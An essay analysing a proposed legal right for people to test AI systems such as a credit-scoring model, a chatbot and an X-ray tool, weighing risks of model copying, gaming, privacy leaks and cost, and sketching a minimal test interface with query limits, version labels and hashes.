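A copied credit model may do less damage than the few queries needed to copy it suggest. A rival lender has different customers, so it would still need its own repayment records to know whether the model works for them. The bigger risk to the model's owner is that someone posts the weights online, where every future applicant could read them. Applicants have no access to the model today, so a right to test would create nearly all of this risk.

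### Copying a chatbot

Competitors copy chatbots through distillation, in which they train their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. They could not copy a chatbot by solving equations for its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that this method takes one to four queries per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would take at least a billion queries. The copier would also need to know how the developer had built the model.

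In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It is common and isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

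If the accusations are true, the companies did this without any right to test. A few hundred protected queries per person would add little to what they could already get. But a law that stopped developers from closing accounts, however many queries those accounts sent, would remove one of the main defences against copying. The number of queries is a better sign of copying than of jailbreaking, because a company collecting training data sends far more than a patient with 300 questions.

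### Gaming as a contest

Lenders worry less about rivals than about applicants who learn how to look creditworthy. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. One player, Jury, chooses a rule for classifying people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and can alter his data before Jury applies it, though this takes effort or money. Jury wants to classify him by his original data, while Contestant wants a good result without putting in more than it is worth.

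Suppose a loan is worth £500 to each applicant, and faking one extra point on the lender's score costs £50. Applicants will fake up to 10 points. If the pass mark is 60 and everyone knows the rule, people with true scores of 50 or more will get loans. The lender can respond by raising the pass mark to 70, so that only people with true scores of at least 60 will find it worth reaching. Its decisions are accurate again, but an honest applicant with a true score of 65 must now either spend £250 faking five points or go without the loan.

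Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for choosing a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of faking data takes certain forms. To use these methods, a lender has to know how hard each piece of data is to fake.

### An experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured those costs with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that assess their creditworthiness from how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app, which recorded data such as the number and timing of calls and texts, but not their content. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants whose phone use made them appear to have a certain trait.

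The app first recorded normal behaviour. In later weeks it offered randomly chosen participants a small payment for changing one habit, such as three shillings for each text they sent. How much people changed each habit showed how easy it was to fake. They could increase their texts more easily than their calls, and outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as one at the 10th.

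Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it classified as, for example, high earners. It used either a standard rule or a "robust" rule that allowed for faking. The standard rule for income took 0.395 cents off the payment for each text sent, while the robust rule took off 0.107 cents. Some participants saw only the goal, while others saw the full rule and a calculator that showed what they would earn if they changed their behaviour. The calculator is close to a test interface, although an applicant with a test interface would have to work out the rule herself.

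The table shows the root mean squared error in the payments, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes. The three traits were income, intelligence test score and overall phone activity.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, all three traits | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule, all three traits | $3.80 | $4.31 |
| Standard rule, income only | $3.24 | $3.87 |
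| Robust rule, income only | $3.23 | $3.66 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased errors by 23%. But a decision-maker who has to disclose can switch to the robust rule, so Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency increases errors by about 8%, from $4.00 with the secret standard rule to $4.31 with the disclosed robust one. For income alone, the increase was 13%. They regard these estimates as upper limits, since a secret rule may leak anyway. But the robust rule also did better than the standard one when both were secret. Compared with a secret robust rule, disclosure increased errors for all three traits by 13% as well.

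These percentages don't apply directly to the loan applicant. The app's rules were poor to begin with. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the differences in income, and the typical error was as large as the average payment. Each result for all three traits is based on 216 to 252 weekly records. People might also try harder for a real loan than for $10. But nobody can check whether a text message was sincere, so a lender that relies on facts it can verify should lose less from disclosure than this app did.

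### Gaming, improving and correcting

The experiment measured only the harm from disclosure, because making more phone calls does not make a person richer. In lending, people can also use what they learn to become better borrowers.

Suppose the invented lender's applicant tests her application with £7,500 less debt and sees that it would pass. The same query could lead her to do any of three things, only the last of which is gaming. She might pay off £7,500, which makes her a safer borrower. She might notice that the lender has counted a £7,500 loan she repaid last year, and get the record corrected. Or she might move the debt into her brother's name for a month, which changes her score but not her finances.

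A company that blocks the query to prevent gaming also blocks the correction, and the Federal Trade Commission found that errors in credit reports are common. When she applies again, the lender can deal with the brother by checking who makes the repayments.

Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". A right to test would replace some of the guesswork on such sites with accurate information, which would help both honest applicants and cheats.

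The argument for secrecy is much stronger for systems that look for wrongdoing. Tramèr and colleagues note that someone who has copied a spam or fraud detector can use the copy to avoid detection. A loan applicant can respond to what he learns by paying off a debt, and the lender can check his income by asking for a payslip, but fraud detection has no equivalent of either. This supports Stewart's position that only licensed representatives should have access in fraud cases.

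### Other people's data

Queries can reveal information about the people whose records a developer used to train a model. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on Amazon's service indirectly leaked summary statistics about the training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, leaked significant information about individual records because it stores some training examples, so anyone who copies the model also copies those examples. If the clinic's vendor used such a model, an attacker could expose strangers' X-rays.

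Customers can already try these attacks on any system they can query. A right to test would add the most danger for systems that are now closed, such as the lender's. The lender could reduce the danger by choosing a type of model that doesn't store its training records.

Testing can also leak personal data. Suppose the lender's interface asks for a name and then fetches that person's credit file. A man could enter his ex-wife's name and learn about her finances from the score. An interface that accepts only typed-in figures avoids this, since the result describes an imaginary person. The clinic can't avoid real data as easily, because its best test cases are real patients. If the tool runs on the vendor's server, staff would have to remove names from two hundred old X-rays before uploading them, and might need a legal basis for sending them at all.

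### The computing bill

Running a credit model costs almost nothing. If 1,000 rejected applicants had each used 50 queries, those 50,000 queries would have cost $25 at Google's minimum price in 2016. The lender would spend far more on building the interface, checking that users are entitled to use it and keeping old versions of the model available.

Chatbots cost more per answer, but a modest test is still cheap. At the price of TokenRhythm Technologies' tests for substituted models, 300 similar questions would cost less than 24 cents. Tests that involve long documents, or agents that work for hours, would cost far more. Either the woman or the developer could afford her test, but a developer that had to answer unlimited free tests would pass the cost on to other customers.

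Free tests also let people avoid paying for ordinary use. If the X-ray vendor charges per image but has to provide a free test mode that returns the same scores, the clinic could run its current patients' images through the test mode. The vendor would have good reason to limit free tests to a fixed number of images, or to charge its normal fee beyond that number.

### Ranking the risks

The table ranks the four risks by how much a right to test would add to what people can already do.

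| System | Largest added risk | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Jailbreaks | Copying | Privacy and expense | Gaming |
| Lender's model | Gaming | Copying | Privacy and expense | Jailbreaks |
| Clinic's X-ray tool | Privacy and expense | Copying | Gaming | Jailbreaks |

For the chatbot, the risks of misuse, jailbreak discovery, copying and gaming are all small if the right covers a few hundred ordinary questions, because any customer can already ask those. Jailbreaks come first because they can do the most harm and because bans are part of the defence against them. The woman gains nothing by gaming a chatbot, since she wants a correct answer.

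The lender faces the largest change, because applicants can't query its model at all today. Jailbreaking isn't a concern, since a credit model returns only a score or a decision. Gaming is a bigger risk than copying because bad loans cost the lender money directly, while a rival that copied the model would gain only part of what it needs. But copying can also lead to gaming, because an applicant who copies the model can tell everyone else how to game it.

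The clinic can already run any image, so a right to test would mainly cost the vendor some fees and require safeguards for patients' old X-rays. Two hundred scores are too few to copy a large image model, though an unlimited free test mode would let a rival buy one licence and collect scores for a whole library of images. Gaming would matter only if the clinic profited from high scores, for example if an insurer paid more for patients the tool marked as likely to have pneumonia.

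## What a minimal test interface could contain

A regulator could limit most of these risks by deciding what a test interface accepts, what it returns and how often one person can use it. Companies already run a few similar systems, and their users have had problems that a regulator would want to avoid.

### Credit-score simulators and insurance quotes

American websites such as myFICO and Credit Karma let people see how their credit scores might change. A user picks an action from a menu, such as paying off a card or missing a payment, and a simulator estimates her new score from the data in her credit file, without changing the file.

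However, the simulator doesn't run the lender's model. Lenders use many scores and often add their own rules about income, so a lender may still refuse someone whose simulated score has gone up. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau compared several scoring models and found that about one person in five would probably get a meaningfully different score from the one a lender would see. In 2017 it ordered the credit agencies Equifax and TransUnion to pay more than $23 million in fines and refunds, partly for misleading customers about whether lenders typically used the scores they sold.

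Online insurance quotes are closer to a test interface because they use the company's real prices. Insurance Europe, which represents insurers, gives the example of an app that calculates a motor premium from a photo of the car and the details a customer enters. A customer could compare quotes for different addresses, but the form asks for true answers, and some insurers treat repeated changes as a sign of fraud. Someone who wants to know how her postcode affects her premium needs a way to tell the insurer that she is only testing.

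### The testing facility that banks must provide

EU payment rules contain a rare legal duty to provide a testing facility for outsiders. If a customer agrees, a licensed payment company can connect to her bank account through a software interface. Article 30(5) of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the bank to also provide a testing facility, and support for it, so that payment companies can check that their software connects and works. Companies that have only applied for a licence can use it too. The facility may not share sensitive information, so it returns invented accounts and transactions. Banks must also announce technical changes to the real interface three months ahead, except in emergencies.

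The testing facilities were due on 14 March 2019. Tink, a Swedish company that needed them for its own business, checked 442 banks in ten countries and found that 41% had missed the deadline. Payment companies also complained that some facilities behaved differently from the live interfaces, so software that passed the test could fail with real accounts.

The payment rules are a precedent for making companies build and support a testing facility, but a payment company uses the facility to test its own software, so a good imitation of the bank is enough. The loan applicant wants to test the lender's software, and an imitation of the lender's model would be useless to her.

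### Researchers' access to large platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, such as a library of public posts, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study large-scale risks, according to the European Commission (2025). To get data that isn't public, they must also be affiliated with a research institution and get approval from a national regulator, which for most large platforms is Coimisiún na Meán.

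Even public data has been hard to get. The broadcaster DW reported the Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) says the Commission objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X appealed in February, according to a WIRED story that Too Long Didn't Read republished as *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

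Access to non-public data has been slower still. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access by then. Accounts from September conflict. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), summarising a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reports that regulators had approved no applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI search summaries. On either account, regulators had approved very few applications, if any, almost a year after applications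 opened.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), one of the rejected teams, describe their application in *If at first you don’t succeed*. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and were rejected about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven points. They couldn't prove that they were university researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If researchers from two universities needed that much help, a similar procedure would exclude almost every bank customer.

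Applicants also have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company holds. *The Great Data Standoff*, by Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues, describes this as a standoff between researchers and platforms. A test interface largely avoids this problem because the form lists the inputs that a user can change.

The Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that non-profit researchers will then have a right to whatever data is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. It is unclear what this means for a chatbot, because ChatGPT writes an answer only after someone sends a question, whereas a public post already exists. OpenAI could therefore argue that a right to public data doesn't include a right to send thousands of queries. The designation is also based on the number of people who use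 ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far the rules apply to the rest of the chatbot. Either way, Article 40 doesn't help the woman with the new medicine, because she isn't a researcher.

### Three proposals

Van den Boom's imaginary insurance dashboard has four parts. The first lists all the data the insurer uses, such as every trip, its speed and the weather. The second shows how much each factor counts, with 35% for hard braking, 25% for driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and smaller shares for speeding, risky areas and mileage. The third is a simulator with sliders that let the driver see how different habits would change her premium. The fourth flags factors that may be unfair, such as a surcharge for driving in an industrial district where many people have to live or work, and shows a notice that she can ask for a review.

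In van den Boom's example, halving the driver's hard braking would cut her premium by 15%, while not driving after 11 p.m. would cut it by 20%. A driver who saw only the list of weights would probably start with her braking. The simulator is more useful because it shows the effect of a change she could make. A minimal interface therefore needs the list of data and the simulator, but it can leave out the weights, which would reveal the insurer's formula to anyone who looked. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) points out that the AI Act treats pricing systems as high-risk only for life and health insurance, so a legislature would also need to specify that motor insurance is covered.

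*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, recommends that chatbots and similar systems have clear version labels that also cover the filters around a model. It cites the image generators DALL-E and Gemini, which added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. A tester who knew only the model's version would have misunderstood the results. The report also recommends that companies explain account closures and answer appeals within a guaranteed time, and that an independent body run deeper access programmes, because a developer that picks its own testers can favour research that doesn't threaten its business.

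*Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, is more general. It gives government a role in clarifying what levels of access evaluators need and with what safeguards, but doesn't define the levels. More recent rules, such as California's on automated decisions, don't give users a way to send test inputs either. Stewart's proposal for rejected applicants is still the closest to a test interface for the people a system affects.

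### An original design

The design below borrows from these proposals and from the bank rules, but no regulator or researcher has proposed it as a whole. Its numbers are illustrative.

The user should enter every test input herself, on a page that states she can make up the values. By law, nothing entered there would count as a statement to the company, so the loan applicant could enter a false income without committing fraud. The company would have to keep these inputs out of her file and later decisions. Otherwise a lender might see that she had tested £20,000 of extra debt and conclude that she was about to borrow it.

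It is harder to prove that the interface runs the model the lender used to refuse her. The refusal letter could give her score and the model's version, and her unaltered application should then produce the same result in the test. But a dishonest lender could recognise her real application and use a fairer model for the altered ones. To prevent this, the lender could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each model, a short code computed from the model's file, on the day the model goes into use. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

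When the regulator inspects the lender, it can ask for the model, check it against the hash, and run it on real applications from the lender's records and test queries from users' own records. The model should give exactly the results people received. If the lender had used another model that changed 1% of results, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one mismatch. Checking for exact matches wouldn't work for a chatbot, whose answers vary. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest the simpler solution of testing through the public interface or the ordinary developer interface, because a company might put a slightly different model behind a special interface for researchers.

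Each output should carry a version label that changes whenever the company changes the model, its filters or its standing instructions. Three months' notice of changes, as in the bank rules, would suit a lender that updates its model once a year. The same notice period would be dangerous for a chatbot, whose developer may need to correct bad medical advice overnight, so a dated public log of changes makes more sense there. The clinic needs notice before an ordinary update so it has time to run its old X-rays through the new version. The lender should keep a retired model available to the people it refused until their testing period ends.

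A lender could return an exact score, a range or only a decision. An exact score reveals the most, but an applicant who sees only "refused" can't tell whether a change brought her closer to approval. A range of five points is a reasonable compromise. The clinic should still see whatever scores the tool normally shows.

Identity checks should use what the company already knows. The lender can print a one-time code in the refusal letter, and the applicant may pass that code to an adviser or a union. The chatbot user's account and the clinic's contract can serve the same purpose. Asking for passports would discourage honest testers and create a new store of personal data.

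The user should be able to download each input and output with the date and version. The company would digitally sign the record so that anyone could check that neither side had altered it since. The file should contain every test, including those that found nothing wrong. *From Explaining to Enabling* cites research showing that people relied much less on an algorithm after seeing it make a single mistake. A patient who sees one bad answer on its own may react the same way, whereas a record of one bad answer in 300 gives her a better basis for deciding when to check.

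A company needs a deadline for answering fault reports, but it shouldn't have to write back to everyone. It could publish one reply to each distinct fault. If a rejected applicant reports a fault, the deadline should be short enough that she can still dispute the decision after the company replies.

Finally, the company must not close an account, raise a price or refuse a later application because of a test that followed the rules. This is the usual safe-harbour promise, except that the company couldn't withdraw it by changing its terms. It wouldn't protect someone looking for help with weapons.

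| | Lender's model | Chatbot | Clinic's X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Anyone the lender has refused, or an adviser with her code | Any account holder | Any customer, and any clinic that is about to buy |
| What she enters | Typed figures for an imaginary applicant | Any question that doesn't seek seriously dangerous help | Old X-rays with names removed |
| What she gets back | A decision and a five-point range | The ordinary answer | The ordinary score, stored apart from patients' records |
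| Free allowance | 30 queries a month for three months | 300 questions a month, by script if she likes, within her plan's usage limits | 200 images before purchase and after each major update |
| Check on the version | Label, hash and inspection | Label and public log of changes | Label, and notice before an update |
| Reply to a reported fault | 30 days | 30 days, published once for each fault | 10 working days if patients could come to harm |

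The chatbot column needs very little building, since it mostly protects what people can already do. The lender's column needs the most.

### Thirty queries for the loan applicant

The invented lender from the earlier examples adds one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt and passes applicants at 60. Suppose that its 35 starting points now come from the applicant's answers to eight other questions, such as time at the current address. She earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and scores 45. This is one way she could spend a month's allowance:

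| Test | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her real application | 1 | Refused, with a score of 45–49, as in the letter |
| Ten changes, one at a time, including an income of £60,000 and no debt | 10 | Either of those two changes would get her the loan |
| Incomes between £30,000 and £60,000, halving the range each time | 5 | The lowest income that passes is between £44,063 and £45,000 |
| Debts between £10,000 and nothing, halving the range each time | 4 | The highest debt that passes is between £2,500 and £3,125 |
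| Mixtures of changes | 5 | Earning £5,000 more and owing £5,000 less would just be enough |
| Other details, starting from an income of £45,000 | 5 | Whether details such as her postcode count against her |

A combination of changes may be the most useful result. If a lender sent a loan applicant only the single nearest counterfactual, it would tell her to earn £45,000, which she might think hopeless. But she might manage a smaller pay rise and pay off half her debt.

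The last five queries let her detect changes too small to show up in the five-point ranges. Her real score is 45, so if another postcode added three points, the interface would still return 45–49. At an income of £45,000 she has exactly 60 points, and any change that lowers her score by even a fraction of a point turns approval into refusal. If she then enters the postcode of a poorer district and the result is a refusal, the model penalises that district. To find changes that would help her, she can start from £44,000, where she is one point short.

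Someone who wants to copy the model can use the same methods. If the interface gave exact scores, he would need 11 queries to recover the ten weights and the starting figure, well within one month's allowance. With five-point ranges, he has to find where each factor pushes the score into the next range. That takes about ten queries per factor, plus about ten more to work out the scale, for a total of about 110. He could run them with four accounts in one month, or with two accounts over three months.

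Returning only decisions would hardly slow down someone trying to work out the approval rule, who could still find it with about 100 queries. The ranges therefore help honest applicants a good deal and reveal little more about the lender's rule.

The allowance protects a complicated model better. Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,150 queries to copy a credit-scoring decision tree. At 30 queries per account per month, that would take 39 accounts in one month, or 13 over three months. If ranges made copying the tree ten times as slow, as they do for the simple model, it would take 384 accounts in one month, or 128 over three. Each account requires a real application that the lender has refused, and such applications are usually recorded on the applicant's credit file.

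A query limit can't keep a simple points system secret from a few people who cooperate. The law could forbid them to sell a reconstructed model while letting them publish their test results. But a lender with such a system should assume that its rule will become known, and check the facts that applicants could most easily fake.

### Whether something cheaper would do

A better explanation could give the applicant much of this without an interface. The lender could be required to state the lowest income, the highest debt, and one combination of the two that would pass. That would replace about 15 of her 30 queries, though she would still have to trust the lender's figures and couldn't ask about her postcode. The interface is most useful to people who suspect that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

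Another option is to give access only to vetted testers. They could run the large comparisons between groups that no single applicant can afford, with much less risk that someone copies or games the system. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal from the non-profit OpenMined that would protect the company further. An auditor writes a test using a mock system and mock data, and the company runs it on the real ones and returns the results.

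But vetting takes time. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited 16 weeks for a refusal, while an applicant under Stewart's scheme has only 30 days to ask for access. Vetted testers also choose their own subjects, and none of them might choose the applicant's lender. They would supplement the interface well but could not adequately replace it.

Protecting users' freedom to test, without requiring companies to build an interface, would cost companies the least. It would be nearly enough for the chatbot user, who would lack only the version label and a reply to her reports. But the clinic would still pay for each image, and the loan applicant would gain nothing. A duty to build an interface is therefore easiest to justify for systems that score people who have no access to them.

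### Small companies

An interface costs about the same however many people use it, so the burden is heavier for small companies. Suppose it costs £100,000 to build. In the first year, that is £1 per refusal for a lender that refuses 100,000 people and £100 for one that refuses 1,000. If only 1% of the people the smaller lender refuses use the interface, it will have spent £10,000 on each of ten users that year.

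A small lender could do the same job by hand. Ten people with 30 queries each would send 300 in a month. If an employee took two minutes to enter each one, the work would take ten hours, or up to 30 if everyone used all three months. The applicant would have to wait for her results, and would probably send her queries in batches. The regulator could still check the answers by inspection. If the lender bought its model, the vendor could build one interface for all its customers, which would also spare each of them from storing old versions.

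The X-ray vendor has an easier task because its customers can already submit images. It only needs to add a test setting, and the limit of 200 images stops a clinic from using that setting for all its daily work.

### Making companies comply

Under the Digital Services Act, the biggest platforms can be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but the EU's courts haven't yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act themselves (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). National courts have heard some cases, at considerable cost to the people who brought them. In one, described in the WIRED story, researchers from the non-profit DRI sued X. A Berlin court ruled that they should have sued in Ireland, where X is based, and they had to appeal before the case could go on. Someone applying for a £5,000 loan couldn't do that over the loan, so a law on testing should let her take a complaint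 to a regulator or a small-claims court where she lives.

It should also give her a quick remedy that doesn't depend on a fine, and the bank rules offer a useful model. If a bank's dedicated interface fails, the bank must let payment companies connect through the interface its own customers use, unless its regulator has exempted it because the dedicated interface works well. Banks generally prefer to avoid that fallback, so they have a reason to keep the dedicated interface working.

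A similar default rule could apply to a lender. If an applicant's code still didn't work ten working days after she complained, a member of staff would have to reconsider her application from the beginning, without seeing the model's score. A chatbot company that had closed a user's account would have to reopen it after ten working days unless it could point to a test that broke the rules. The clinic could stop paying for the X-ray tool until the vendor restored the test setting.
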